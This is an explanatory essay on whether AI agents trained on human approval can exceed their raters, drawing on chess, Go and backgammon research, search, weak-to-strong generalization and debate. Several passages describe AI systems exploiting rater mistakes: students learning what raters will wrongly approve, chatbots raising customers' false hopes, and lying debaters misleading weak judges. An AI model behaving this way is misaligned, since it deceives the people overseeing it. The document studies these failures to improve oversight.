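Zhang and colleagues prove that the network can't beat the best player in this setting without lowering the temperature. If it merely reproduces the average of $k$ players' habits, its expected reward $R$ is the average of theirs:

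$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i)$$

They also prove that, at a low temperature, the network can beat the best player in certain cases. In one, a single expert plays correctly except for mistakes made uniformly at random. In another, several experts each play perfectly in some kinds of position and randomly in the others. For example, suppose one expert knows openings, another knows endgames, and each position has 30 legal moves, only one of which is best. The best move gets an average probability of about 0.52, because one expert always plays it and the other picks it once in 30 tries. Every other move gets about 0.02. At a low temperature, the network plays both openings and endgames perfectly, which neither expert can do.

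The proofs assume that experts err uniformly at random, so every bad move is equally likely. This leaves out the main difficulty for approval training, which is that raters make some mistakes more often than others. The experiment is better evidence, because real players also make some mistakes more often than others, and the low-rated networks still gained hundreds of points.

The gain came mostly from a few important positions. In games against the weakest version of Stockfish, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of about two percentage points per position, but by more than five in some positions. The network's move matched Stockfish's first choice 30% of the time, up from 23%. A weak player may play reasonably for many moves and then blunder away a piece. If different players blunder at different moments, the most common move in each position is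 usually not a blunder.

### Why the stronger players taught it less

The network trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these players were too similar to each other. They hypothesize that people rated 1000 play roughly like those rated 1500 with extra random mistakes, but that people rated 1500 don't play like those rated 2000 with mistakes added. In positions that occurred often enough to show how widely players' choices varied, they found that variety fell as the rating limit rose. Most of these positions come from openings and endgames, because middlegame positions rarely repeat.

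The two weaker networks ended up at roughly the same rating, perhaps because about 1500 was the best a fairly small network could play without seeing the board. If so, the third network's failure would be weaker evidence about its teachers. Training larger networks on the same games would help to distinguish this explanation from one based on the teachers.

If combining judgements helps because raters make different mistakes, it should help less when the raters are experts. Stronger chess players make fewer random blunders for pooling to remove, and more of their errors are ones that other experts share. An agent trained by beginners might therefore surpass its raters easily, while one trained by grandmasters would gain much less.

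Zhang and colleagues cite research in which voting teams of different Go programs played better than teams of similar ones, even when the similar programs were individually stronger. This is a cleaner test than the crowd matches because the programs didn't discuss their moves. Copies of one program tend to make the same errors, so extra votes add little, as the formula for the effective number of raters implies.

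Averaging of this kind can make a network better than its teachers, but it can't produce an idea that none of them had. Zhang and colleagues make this point too, and say they present no evidence of "novel abstract reasoning". In approval training, by contrast, the agent can come up with new ideas itself, while the raters' random errors cancel when their judgements are combined.

### A strong student with a weak teacher

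In the experiments so far, many people's errors cancelled because the learner could not predict them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Collin Burns, Jan Leike and others at OpenAI, studied a harder case, in which a capable network learns from a single, less capable teacher. The teacher was a weak language model, in place of a human rater.

One of their tests used chess puzzles, in which the model has to find the best move. They trained the weak model on 50,000 puzzles with the correct answers, then had it give its most likely move for another 50,000. They then trained the strong model on those answers, including the mistakes. Finally, they tested both models on 5,000 new puzzles.

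A common measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct answers} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

Suppose the teacher solves 40% of the puzzles, and the student would solve 80% after training on correct answers. If the student solves 50% after training on the teacher's answers, it has recovered a quarter of the gap, a value of 0.25. A value of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a value of 1 means it does as well as it would have after training on correct answers.

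*Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) gives results for the same three kinds of task, but they appear to restate the original findings rather than independently replicate them. On language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered much of the gap when they were close to the teacher in ability, but less when they were further apart. With the same teacher, larger students recovered a smaller share.

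That pattern gives less reason to hope that a very strong agent will avoid repeating its raters' errors. But recovering a smaller share of a wider gap can still improve accuracy more. For example, recovering 20% of a 50-point gap adds ten points of accuracy, while recovering 60% of a ten-point gap adds six.

The students recovered least in reward modelling, where they predicted which of two chatbot answers people prefer. They rarely recovered more than 20% of the gap. This task is the closest of the three to approval training, although it involves conversation rather than games.

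Students fall short partly because they learn the teacher's mistakes as well as its knowledge. Burns and colleagues found that strong models overfitted the labels produced by weaker ones. A capable student may learn its teacher's mistakes better than a simple one, because it can detect more of the regularities in them. An agent that has learned from millions of human games might be especially good at predicting what human raters will wrongly like.

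### Did the student already know the game?

A student that outperforms its teacher may be using knowledge it had before the teacher gave it any labels. Language models first learn by predicting huge amounts of text, a stage called pretraining, and for the models in this experiment that text included chess games. The models could solve some of the puzzles without further training, which Burns and colleagues note makes a strong baseline.

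Suppose the student in the example above could already solve 45% of the puzzles before it saw the teacher's answers. It was then already five points ahead of its teacher, so training on the teacher's labels added only five points to its final ten-point lead. Some of that gain may come from learning the format of the task. If the student had started at 55%, it would still finish ahead of its teacher, even though the labels had made it worse.

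An approval experiment with human raters could mislead in the same way. If amateurs rated the moves of an agent pretrained on grandmasters' games, the agent might end up far stronger than the amateurs. That would show that their approval hadn't destroyed what the agent knew, but not that it could have taught the agent to play so well. A fair test would measure the agent before and after training on approval, and also train an agent that starts with no knowledge of the game.

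Zhang and colleagues' networks largely avoid this problem because they learned only from games below the rating limit. They also didn't look ahead, so their gains can't have come from search, which can produce strong play even with an evaluation function learned from weak players. Their results are therefore the better evidence that a learner can surpass its teachers by averaging out their errors. The puzzle results are more relevant to whether weak supervision can bring out an existing ability.

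Chess puzzles are also favourable positions for learning from weak teachers. Each has a clearly best move, often because it wins material or forces checkmate. Errors on them are more likely to be oversights, which differ from player to player, than mistaken principles that everyone shares. So success on puzzles would not show that a student can correct its raters' views about quiet positional moves.

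More recently, *Trust Functions* (2026) trained strong students on a weak teacher's judgements while learning which of them to trust. Its tests include chess puzzles, in which the student reads a list of the pieces and their squares and names one move, which counts as correct only if it matches the puzzle's answer. The students are Qwen3 language models, which were also pretrained, so it is still unclear what they already knew.

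Selecting which judgements to train on could help where pooling can't, because it can leave out the decisions most raters get wrong. In the earlier example, a panel of 101 was right 98% of the time on four-fifths of decisions and 2% of the time on the rest. An agent trained only on the first group would no longer learn to avoid the brilliant sacrifices. But the vote looks the same in both groups, so the designer needs other evidence, such as game results, to tell them apart. The agent also has to learn the right moves for the omitted decisions from something other than its raters.

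## Can search get better play out of a fixed judge?

An agent can correct some of its raters' mistakes by using the rules of the game. The rules determine exactly what can follow each move, though not which moves are good. A search program applies the judge to positions several moves ahead and works backwards to evaluate the moves available now. The judge stays the same, so any improvement comes from looking ahead.

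### Looking three moves ahead

Suppose a chess judge counts only material, with a pawn worth 1, a rook 5 and a queen 9, and scores a position as White's total minus Black's. In one position, material is level and the queens attack each other. Both queens are defended, Black's only by its king. White can take an undefended pawn with a knight, or give check with a rook that the black king can capture.

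After one move, the judge scores the pawn capture at +1 and the rook check at 0, so the program takes the pawn. If it looks three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, it applies the same judge to these positions instead:

| White's move | Black's reply | White's best next move | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the pawn | Takes White's queen | Recaptures | +1 |
| Takes the pawn | Retreats the queen | Takes another pawn | +2 |
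| Rook check | King takes the rook | Takes the unguarded queen | +4 |
| Rook check | King steps away | Takes the unguarded queen | +9 |

Black wants a low score, so Black would answer the pawn capture by trading queens, which gives +1, and the rook check by taking the rook, which gives +4. White gives check because it leads to the higher score.

This method is called minimax, because the players take turns choosing the maximum and the minimum. Programmers call the positions where the search stops leaves, and each move by one side a ply. If $j(s)$ is the judge's score for position $s$, and $s_a$ is the position after move $a$, the score from a search of depth $d$ is

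$$V_0(s) = j(s), \qquad V_d(s) = \begin{cases} \max_a V_{d-1}(s_a) & \text{if White is to move} \\ \min_a V_{d-1}(s_a) & \text{if Black is to move} \end{cases}$$

If the game has ended in $s$, the actual result replaces the judge's score.

A search that stopped after two plies would score the pawn capture at −8, because it would count White's queen as lost and miss the recapture. Many programs avoid this with quiescence search, which follows captures until the position is quiet before applying the judge.

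The search finds the trick of luring a king away from the queen it guards because the rules force Black to answer a check and let White capture an unguarded queen. The judge's scoring doesn't cover this trick. A human rater who disapproves of the rook check on sight might likewise approve of the position two plies later, when Black's queen is gone.

The rules can help even when the judge is useless. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Don Beal and Martin Smith showed in 1994 that deeper search improves chess play even if the leaves get random scores. This is probably because a player with more moves has more chances of a high score. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the highest of 10 averages 0.91 and the highest of 30 averages 0.97. The search therefore favours positions where its own side has many moves and the opponent has few, which is usually an advantage in chess.

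With unlimited computing power, the search tree would cover the whole remaining game, as *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing* (2012) notes. Every leaf would then have a true result, so the judge wouldn't matter. Real chess programs stop far short of this, so it takes experiments to find out how much search can add to a weak judge.

### Beginners' judgement with deeper search

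Paulsen and Fürnkranz (2010), in *A Moderately Successful Attempt to Train Chess Evaluation Functions of Different Strengths*, wanted chess programs that would play as weakly as particular groups of people. They collected games in which White was rated about 1000, 1200, 1400 or 1600, and learned a separate evaluation function for each rating level. As in Tesauro's comparison training, they treated each move played as better than all the alternatives, about 29 per position. They put the learned weights into TSCP, a simple chess program.

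In 100-game matches with a two-ply search plus quiescence search, the function learned from players rated 1600 beat the one learned from players rated 1000 by 63.5 to 36.5. That score corresponds to an Elo lead of about 96 points, although the two groups of players were 600 points apart. The lead may come partly from the amount of data, since the 1600 function was trained on almost four times as many comparisons. With a four-ply search, it won by only 53 to 47.

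Paulsen and Fürnkranz then let the programs play on the Free Internet Chess Server, mostly against people. Each program played about 1,000 fast games with a one-ply search and about 1,000 in which it searched as deeply as its time allowed. These are the resulting ratings:

| Rating of the players who supplied the moves | One ply | Free depth |
|---|---|---|
| About 1000 | 1088 | 1839 |
| About 1200 | 1143 | 1874 |
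| About 1400 | 1122 | 1891 |
| About 1600 | 1105 | 1898 |

Deeper search raised the 1000 function's rating by 751 points, enough for an expected score of about 0.99 points per game against its one-ply version. Training on moves by players rated 1600 instead of beginners added only 17 points at one ply and 59 at free depth. In slower games, free depth raised the 1000 function's rating from 1348 to 2003.

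This is strong evidence that search can get much better play out of a fixed evaluation function, but weaker evidence that the programs surpassed the people they learned from. Those people's ratings came from a different pool of players, so the program rated 1839 on the server wasn't necessarily 839 points stronger than they were. They also only played moves, rather than approving or rejecting them, and learning from thousands of their games may have averaged out many of their random errors before the search began.

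The quality of the judge still mattered, and in these matches it mattered more when the search was deeper. TSCP's original hand-made evaluation function scored 62% against the four learned ones at two plies and 70% at four plies.

### Human knowledge at grandmaster level

IBM's Deep Blue combined human judgement with deep search, and it beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997. Its designers report in *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) that the program's evaluation function recognised about 8,000 features, and that people created and tuned the large majority of them by hand. In three minutes, the program could search every line to an average depth of about 12 plies, and it followed forcing lines further.

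None of the grandmasters who advised on Deep Blue was as strong as Kasparov. Their knowledge, applied to more than 100 million positions a second, was enough to win the match, but a one-point margin over six games doesn't establish that Deep Blue was the stronger player.

An earlier version of Deep Blue had lost to Kasparov 4 to 2 in 1996. Campbell and colleagues then decided that its search was acceptable and spent most of the time before the rematch on the evaluation function. They added many features to address problems seen in the 1996 games and in practice games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. They also more than doubled the number of chess chips, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed. The new features were still human judgements, but game results had shown the designers where their earlier judgements were wrong.

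The Deep Blue team used a version of comparison training to check its hand-tuned weights for pawns that shelter the king, and found them systematically too low. Campbell and colleagues say there is some evidence that raising these weights improved Deep Blue's play. Paulsen and Fürnkranz say the training made a crucial difference in the match.

In *Simulating Human Grandmasters*, David, van den Herik and colleagues (2009) trained a whole evaluation function on expert moves. They took one position from each of 10,000 games between grandmasters rated above 2600 and used half of these positions for training. Their program started with 100 random sets of weights for 35 parameters. In each of 200 rounds, it tested how often each set chose the grandmaster's move when looking one ply ahead, then combined the more successful sets to make new ones.

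The best set matched the grandmaster's move in only 31% of the positions kept for testing. Yet with a full search, the program scored 50.9% over 500 games against Crafty, the program that Gomboc and colleagues had damaged and repaired. An evaluation function that disagrees with experts about most moves before a full search can therefore support very strong play.

However, the two programs had different search methods, so a good search may have made up for a worse evaluation function. The training data also reflected game results as well as expert choice, because David and colleagues used only positions in which the player to move went on to win. They later improved the program by having ten versions play each other and keeping the more successful ones, which raised its score against Crafty to 60.9%. That improvement came from game results, so it isn't evidence of how far the grandmasters'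 moves alone could have taken the program.

### Mistakes that survive the search

Search helps when the judge is more accurate about later positions than about the present one. In the rook example, the material count was misleading at first but correct two plies later. If the judge's mistake persists at every leaf, search doesn't remove it.

Paulsen and Fürnkranz's functions made a mistake of this kind. They valued a queen at slightly more than five pawns, a rook at about 3.3 and a bishop at about 2.5. A program with these weights would trade its queen for a rook and a bishop, which add up to 5.8. By the usual values of 9, 5 and 3, that trade loses a pawn's worth of material. Searching ten plies past the trade doesn't correct the mistake, because the imbalance remains and the judge misvalues it at every leaf. The search would reveal the mistake only if it reached a point where the missing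 queen led to further material loss or checkmate.

The earlier error bound leads to the same conclusion. If no leaf score is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, no backed-up score is either, because taking a maximum or minimum never enlarges the largest error. The agent therefore loses at most $2\varepsilon$ on a decision, as it did without search. The guarantee improves only if the judge's errors are smaller at the leaves.

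Search also selects for positions that the judge overrates. Suppose the judge wildly overrates White's chances in one position out of 1,000, scattered at random, and each side always has 35 legal moves. White can reach such a position in a single move about 3.4% of the time, and a one-ply search will choose it. A three-ply search examines 42,875 leaves, of which about 43 are overrated. But Black makes the second move, so White's first move will look wonderful only if White can reach an overrated position after every one of Black's 35 replies, which almost never happens by chance.

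An opponent therefore protects the search from the judge's isolated errors, but not from errors it repeats across similar positions. If the judge overrates attacks on the king, it will overrate nearly every leaf that follows an unsound attack, whatever Black replies. The backgammon experts' preference for the wrong defensive point was probably also this kind of error, because checkers often stay on a point for many moves. Without an opponent, as in writing an essay, search can exploit isolated errors too, much as training does when it pushes the judge's score too far.

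### When deeper search makes worse choices

Around 1980, Dana Nau, Don Beal and Judea Pearl found that in some games deeper search consistently leads to worse decisions. Nau (1983) tested this on a simple invented game in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*. Each square of a board has a random value of +1 or −1. The players take turns dividing the board into equal strips and keeping only one. The first player divides it vertically and the second horizontally. The value of the last square decides who wins. The judge scores a position by the share of remaining squares that favour the player who has just moved.

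In the version with seven moves and five choices per move, the program had to choose between a winning move and a losing one. A one-ply search chose correctly 59.4% of the time, but a five-ply search did so only 53.8% of the time, little better than chance. A six-ply search was always right, because it reached positions close enough to the end of the game for the judge to make no mistakes.

Taking the maximum of several unreliable scores can make errors more likely. If White has five moves that all lose, and the judge independently mistakes each lost position for a win 10% of the time, at least one move will look winning with probability $1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$. When Black chooses, the same effect can make positions that White is winning look lost. Nau proved that, under certain conditions, if players have enough choices per move, a deeper search is more likely to give every move the same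 top score, so the program has to choose at random.

He also tested a game with the same moves but with the squares filled in differently. Each move adds or subtracts a point, and the final total decides the winner, so positions that share most of their moves tend to be equally good or bad. With seven moves and five choices per move, a one-ply search chose correctly 96.9% of the time and a five-ply search 99.8%. Chess is more like this game, because one move usually changes only a small part of the position.

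Another reason chess may escape the problem is that its games can end early. A search that reaches checkmate gets a true result, however poor the judge. Nau reports Pearl's finding that, in one class of games, deeper search helped only if each extra ply cut the judge's error by more than half. When Pearl added early endings at random, the problem disappeared.

Luštrek, Gams and Bratko (2005), in *Why Minimax Works*, found a simpler sufficient condition, that errors become less likely in deeper searches. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), Nau, Luštrek and colleagues concluded in *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010) that the problem is worst when players have many choices, neighbouring positions differ greatly in value and the judge can give only a few different scores. It was not widespread in real games, but they found it in some parts of chess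 and in variants of Kalah, a game of sowing seeds into pits.

A human rater would probably meet the condition in tactical positions, where a few moves settle who wins material. Search is riskier if it leads to positions unlike any the rater has seen. The rater's errors could then grow with search depth, and it would be better to trust the rater's judgement of the present position than to search.

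### Teaching the agent what the search found

Search as described so far helps only while the program is choosing a move. A program can also learn from its searches, as AlphaGo Zero does when it trains its network to propose the moves that its search chose. Copying search results into the network is called distillation, and the repeated cycle of search and distillation is called expert iteration.

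The robotics researcher Eric Jang explains the gain in *Eric Jang*, a Dwarkesh Podcast episode about rebuilding AlphaGo. If a network learns to predict the outcome of 1,000 steps of search, the next 1,000 steps can start where the last ones ended. The original AlphaGo used this kind of search when playing but not during training, as fig points out in *fig's shortform*.

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, first posted in 2017, Paul Christiano describes search as a way to improve any policy it starts from. Repeatedly searching and training the policy on the results moves it towards a fixed point, where further search no longer changes its choices. The agent's skill at that point depends on what scores the leaves of the search tree.

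AlphaGo Zero also has a judge at the leaves of its search, the part of its network that estimates who will win. Like a reward model trained on human ratings, this judge stays fixed during a single search, but between rounds training adjusts it to match the results of finished games. If it underrates a sacrifice that wins 60% of the time, and the program sometimes tries that sacrifice in games against itself, the results will raise the estimate. Later searches will choose the sacrifice more often.

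A frozen judge can't learn from those wins. In the three-move example, the rater scores the sacrifice at 0.48 and the pawn push at 0.58, although their true winning chances are 0.60 and 0.55. Suppose a six-ply search raises the sacrifice's score to 0.54, because its merits are clearer six plies later, and leaves the push at 0.58. The search still chooses the push, and the network learns to propose it. As the network proposes fewer poor moves, later searches may reach a little deeper, but if the rater's scores there are much the same, the agent will settle on the push permanently.

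If the six-ply search had raised the sacrifice to 0.59, the network would have learned to play it on sight, even though the rater would still reject it. Search and distillation can therefore take an agent beyond the 0.55 that this rater's recognition skill allowed. The new limit is the best play the search can find using the rater's judgement of later positions.

A designer could loosen even this limit by using the human judge only to start the process. In the first round, the network learns to predict scores from a six-ply search that uses the rater at the leaves. In the second, the network's own predictions score the leaves. If it copies perfectly and the search covers every line, those predictions already include six plies of search, so the new scores are worth twelve. After $k$ rounds of depth $d$,

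$$v_k(s) = V_{kd}(s)$$

Once $kd$ exceeds the length of any game, every score comes from a result under the rules, and the rater's opinions no longer affect it. Real networks copy imperfectly and real searches skip most lines, so errors could build up. But the calculation shows that a program can start from expert approval and not stay limited by it, as long as true results keep entering the loop.

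Jang says the search "will fall apart" without something to ground the network's estimates. If programs usually resign before the end of a game, the network can lose the ability to evaluate late positions. Wrong scores then spread back through the tree, and the search recommends worse moves than the network would have proposed without it. One remedy is to make the programs play some of their games, say 10%, to the end.

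### Search without the rules of a game

In chess, the rules determine which moves are possible, what position follows each one and who has won. Few tasks outside games have rules this complete. Mathematics comes close if a program can check each step of a proof, as AlphaProof's formal system does. An agent writing software can run its code and see what happens, though tests may not cover everything the user wants.

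To search over medical advice or business plans, the agent needs a model that predicts what each action will lead to. The search can then favour a bad plan because the rater overrates the predicted outcome, or because the model predicts an outcome that would never occur. Trying plans in the real world corrects both errors, but it takes time and may do harm, and the agent is then learning from results rather than from expert approval alone.

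Christiano suggests that an agent could think for longer, or break a question into pieces and answer each one. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turns this into a training method that combines solutions to easier subproblems into a training signal for harder ones. A person who can't judge a long plan as a whole might still be able to judge each step, and combining those judgements could produce a better one than they would make on sight.

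Search works best when the knowledge needed already exists but nobody has put it together. It can't supply a missing fact about the world. In a comment on Christiano's post, Charlie Steiner pointed out that somebody eventually wins a game of Go even if both players move badly, which gives AlphaGo Zero a signal that the general method lacks. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded".

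The difference between knowing the result of each step and predicting it matters more as the reasoning gets longer. A chess program can follow ten legal moves and be certain of the resulting position. If a doctor's prediction about each step of a treatment is right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, a chain of ten predictions is entirely right only about 60% of the time. A rater who judged the predicted outcomes perfectly would still often approve of one that won't happen.

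## How far can tools raise what a rater can judge?

Search gets more out of a judge without changing it, but a designer can also try to improve the judge. Instead of marking moves by eye, raters can watch a computer play a position out, listen to advisers argue about it, or have a model do some of the marking. They may also get better at the game by studying the agent. Anything that raises the raters' recognition skill raises the limit on what their approval can teach. But a tool that shows raters how games end also brings their approval closer to an outcome reward, which the ceiling argument doesn't cover.

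### Playing a position to the end

By the early 1990s, backgammon experts were using computers to judge which of two plays was better. They set up the position after each play and had the computer play both to the end several thousand times with different dice. They chose the play with the better average result. Tesauro wrote in 1995 that these simulations, called rollouts, were quickly becoming the standard way to analyse a decision, although each one usually took several hours of computing.

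The games have to be numerous because dice add so much luck. If the result of a single game typically varies by about 1.3 points, then after 5,000 games for each play, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

$$1.3\sqrt{\frac{2}{5000}} \approx 0.026$$

TD-Gammon's advantage of nearly a tenth of a point over Sylvester's play would be obvious at this precision, but an advantage of 0.02 points would not. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 points would take more than 30,000 games for each play.

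The program playing the rollout games doesn't have to be an expert. Many people used Expert Backgammon, a commercial program that played below expert level. Tesauro reports a consensus that rollouts by intermediate programs could be trusted in most normal positions without too much contact between the two sides.

A likely reason is that the program's mistakes lower the results of both plays by about the same amount. If one play is worth 0.20 points and the other 0.12, and later mistakes lose 0.15 points in either case, the rollout will show 0.05 and −0.03. Both estimates are too low, but they still rank the plays correctly. Tesauro gives a similar explanation for TD-Gammon's evaluations, which were commonly off by a tenth of a point or more and still ranked the plays well.

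The mistakes stop cancelling out when one play requires more skill afterwards than the other. In an earlier example, a rook sacrifice won 60% of the time for a player who could follow it up, but only 45% if the expert played on. A program that attacks no better than the expert would also win about 45%, so its rollouts would count against the sacrifice however many games it played. Backgammon positions with a lot of contact are complicated in this way, and experts trusted the weaker programs less in those positions and on when to double the stakes.

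Even so, rollouts can help an agent outperform the program that plays them out, for the same reason that MONA's guarantee holds. A rater of modest skill who approved whatever did best in the rollouts could therefore train an agent better than the program, and perhaps better than the rater. But the rater would only be reporting a result, so the approval would effectively be an outcome reward.

### Letting the rater see a little further

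Raters often see some of what follows a move but not how the game ends. Suppose the rater waits until $h$ more moves have been played and then scores the position. The average approval for move $a$ in position $s$ is

$$A_h(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,j(s_h)\,\right]$$

Here $s_h$ is the position $h$ moves later, and $j$ is the rater's score, which the actual result replaces if the game has ended by then. With $h = 0$, this is prejudgement. If $h$ is longer than any game, only the results count.

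Having the rater judge a move partway through the game has an advantage, because final results are noisy. A designer who looked only at results would need about 800 games with each move to tell one that wins 60% of the time from one that wins 55%, if the difference has to be twice its standard error. A rater who can see after ten moves whether an attack has worked might need far fewer. But the agent then inherits whatever errors the rater still makes at that point.

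When real consequences are slow or dangerous, a designer can simulate them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with a shopping chatbot in *RLHS*. In each conversation, a customer with a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, chose among three products. The chatbot could see the products' features, but the customer had to ask about them. A purchase that failed the requirement scored −1, and no purchase scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying 800 dollars when a 600-dollar product would have been suitable scored 0.75.

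A customer who rates the conversation immediately is rating a prediction. Liang and colleagues compare the value that a rater expects with the value after a simulated outcome, roughly as follows:

$$\text{foresight} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim B}\,[U(s)] \qquad\qquad \text{hindsight} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim W}\,[U(s)]$$

$U(s)$ is how well things turn out for the customer if the world is in state $s$. $B$ is what the customer believes after talking to the chatbot, and $W$ is what the simulator predicts. What the chatbot tells the customer can change $B$, but it can't change $W$ if the simulator never sees the conversation. The chatbot then gains nothing by raising false hopes, even if the simulator is sometimes wrong.

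In training, a larger language model played both the customer and the simulator. When it gave feedback immediately, its satisfaction rose while the true score fell. When it first learned something about the outcome, both rose. Liang and colleagues then tested the resulting chatbots on 200 people:

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
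| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought. The feedback had changed what the chatbots learned, although the raters were no better at foreseeing a bad purchase.

The customers, though, lacked a fact rather than skill. Anyone who wants an 8K television can judge the purchase once they know its resolution, but a chess rater who sees three more moves may still not know what to make of the position. The simulator's errors also matter more in chess. If the simulator plays attacks badly, it will show the rater a sound sacrifice failing, and the rater will reject the sacrifice for what looks like a good reason. Keeping the simulator independent of the agent prevents manipulation but doesn't add chess knowledge.

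### How a debate shortens the game tree

A designer can give the rater a critic instead of showing what happens next. A rater can often confirm a fault that someone else has found, as we saw with the blunder that loses a queen. But a critic can be wrong, and may flag a sacrifice as failing to a certain reply when the attacker has an answer that the rater can't see.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed extending criticism into a debate between two agents. Both agents answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judges which gave the most true and useful information. One agent's gain is the other's loss. They hoped that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", so that training would push both agents towards honesty.

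Go is their clearest example. A novice can't tell whether a move recommended by AlphaZero is good. But the novice can ask a second copy for the best reply, then ask the first copy to answer it, and so on until the game ends. Then the novice only has to count the score. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) reverses the comparison, treating any two-player game with a winner and a loser as a debate about who should win.

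One line of play can stand in for the whole tree because the critic chooses where to attack. The defender of a winning move can answer any reply, while the critic of a move that doesn't win can pick the reply that refutes it. With 35 legal moves at each turn, there are about 1.8 billion ways to play six plies, and the judge sees only one.

A debate in moves is closely related to the searches in the previous section. Suppose the debate stops after $d$ plies and the judge scores the final position, with the defender wanting a high score and the critic a low one. With perfect play on both sides, the score is the minimax value $V_d(s)$ that a full search would give. The debaters do the searching, so the judge evaluates only one leaf. A judge who overrates attacks on the king will still overrate them, unless the debate continues until the attack succeeds or fails.

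Debaters can also break a large claim into smaller ones. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. Alice states how many there are below about a million, and how many of those are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one of the halves must be wrong too. Bob names that half, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime and do some addition, without counting the primes.

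### What the theorem assumes

The mathematical result behind debate replaces the human with an algorithm $H$ that answers simple questions quickly, in the sense used earlier for NP. A debate about a question $q$, with statements $x_0$ to $x_{n-1}$, has the form

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, \ldots, x_{n-1})$$

An agent can win a debate if it can make an opening statement, answer whatever its opponent says, and keep doing so until the judge agrees. If the judge only checks one agent's answer, this method covers the problems in NP. If the number of statements can grow with the size of the question, debate covers PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but perhaps an enormous amount of time. PSPACE is thought to be much larger than NP, and it includes perfect play at Go with a limit on the number of moves.

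The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, that the judge never errs on the final question, and that the debate stays reasonably short. It probably doesn't cover chess on giant boards without a move limit, because winning there can take exponentially many moves. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy, since no training method is likely to produce perfect debaters.

Later work relaxed some of these conditions. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives protocols in which the debater arguing for the correct answer keeps its advantage even with limited computing time. But *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this line of work still treats the human's judgements as defining what is correct, so it doesn't allow for the human being wrong.

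That makes sense for questions of taste, but it is a serious limitation in chess. If 100 experts would all call a winning position lost, a debate that faithfully reports their judgement will give the same wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for human mistakes, and states its guarantees in terms of two rates for each round: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the human carries out the check incorrectly. If a check passes false claims 30% of the time, five independent rounds would let through about one false claim in 400. But if the rater carries out 2% of the checks incorrectly, about one debate in ten will contain at least one such mistake.

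Positional judgement is also hard to settle by debate, because a debate follows one line of argument and a position's value may depend on many small things at once. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could state a total and let the other challenge any part of it. This works well when the parts simply add up, but in board games they often don't. In backgammon, Tesauro explains, holding the 7 point helps a player who still has other checkers to bring home but hurts once those checkers are home. The judge could therefore be unable to weigh a position's features even if the debaters agreed on every one.

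Irving and colleagues would let a debater argue that a question can't be settled within the debate. To prove this, the debater would have to keep the game undecided against an opponent trying to finish it. For a quiet chess move, "can't be settled" would often be the honest answer. The rater would then not mark down a good move, but the agent would learn nothing from the debate about whether to play it.

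### Debates with liars in them

Irving and colleagues first tested debate on images of handwritten digits. They trained a network to identify a digit from six random pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time. Two debating programs had access to the whole image. One claimed the correct digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing six pixels in all. The network then picked the correct claim 88.9% of the time. With only four pixels, debate raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

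The dishonest debater had to name its false digit in advance. When it could wait to see which wrong answer the network might accept, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the six-pixel debates. Similarly, a chess debater who says "this sacrifice fails to the knight check" is easier to catch than one who says the sacrifice looks unsound. Neither debater could fake the pixels, just as a chess debater can't make an illegal move.

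Amateur chess players have played informal games called deception chess, in which a weak player faces a chess program with advice from three stronger players, two of whom secretly want the weak player to lose. In the first game, the player was rated very roughly 800 to 900 and the advisers 1500 to 1600. He won, but at the end he thought there was a 70% chance that one of the liars was honest. The liars had mostly recommended good moves to earn his trust, and one had talked him out of a mistake that the honest adviser was urging.

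Late in that game the honest adviser proposed a pawn push that gave up material for a simple winning endgame. Everyone was suspicious of it, and the player chose another move. An adviser who is right about a sacrifice can sound just like one who is lying, and the player had no quick way to tell them apart.

In the second game, a beginner with advisers rated around 1900 lost. Short of time, he followed a liar's advice to capture a rook, despite the honest adviser's strong objection, which let his opponent take his queen on the next move. The refutation was one move long, so a weak judge can reject even an easily checked argument if there is no time to check it. For much of the game, the advisers could not usefully discuss more than a move or two ahead and fell back on general principles, which the liars could also quote. Two games with different players and a confused beginner can't establish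 how the skill gap matters, but they show how a debate can fail once the judge can't follow specific sequences of moves.

### Do judges do better after a debate?

Larger experiments mostly use factual questions. They often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer, which in the usual design is wrong half the time. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges in earlier work with language models agreed more with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate. A rater may therefore judge less accurately with a very capable consultant than with a mediocre one.

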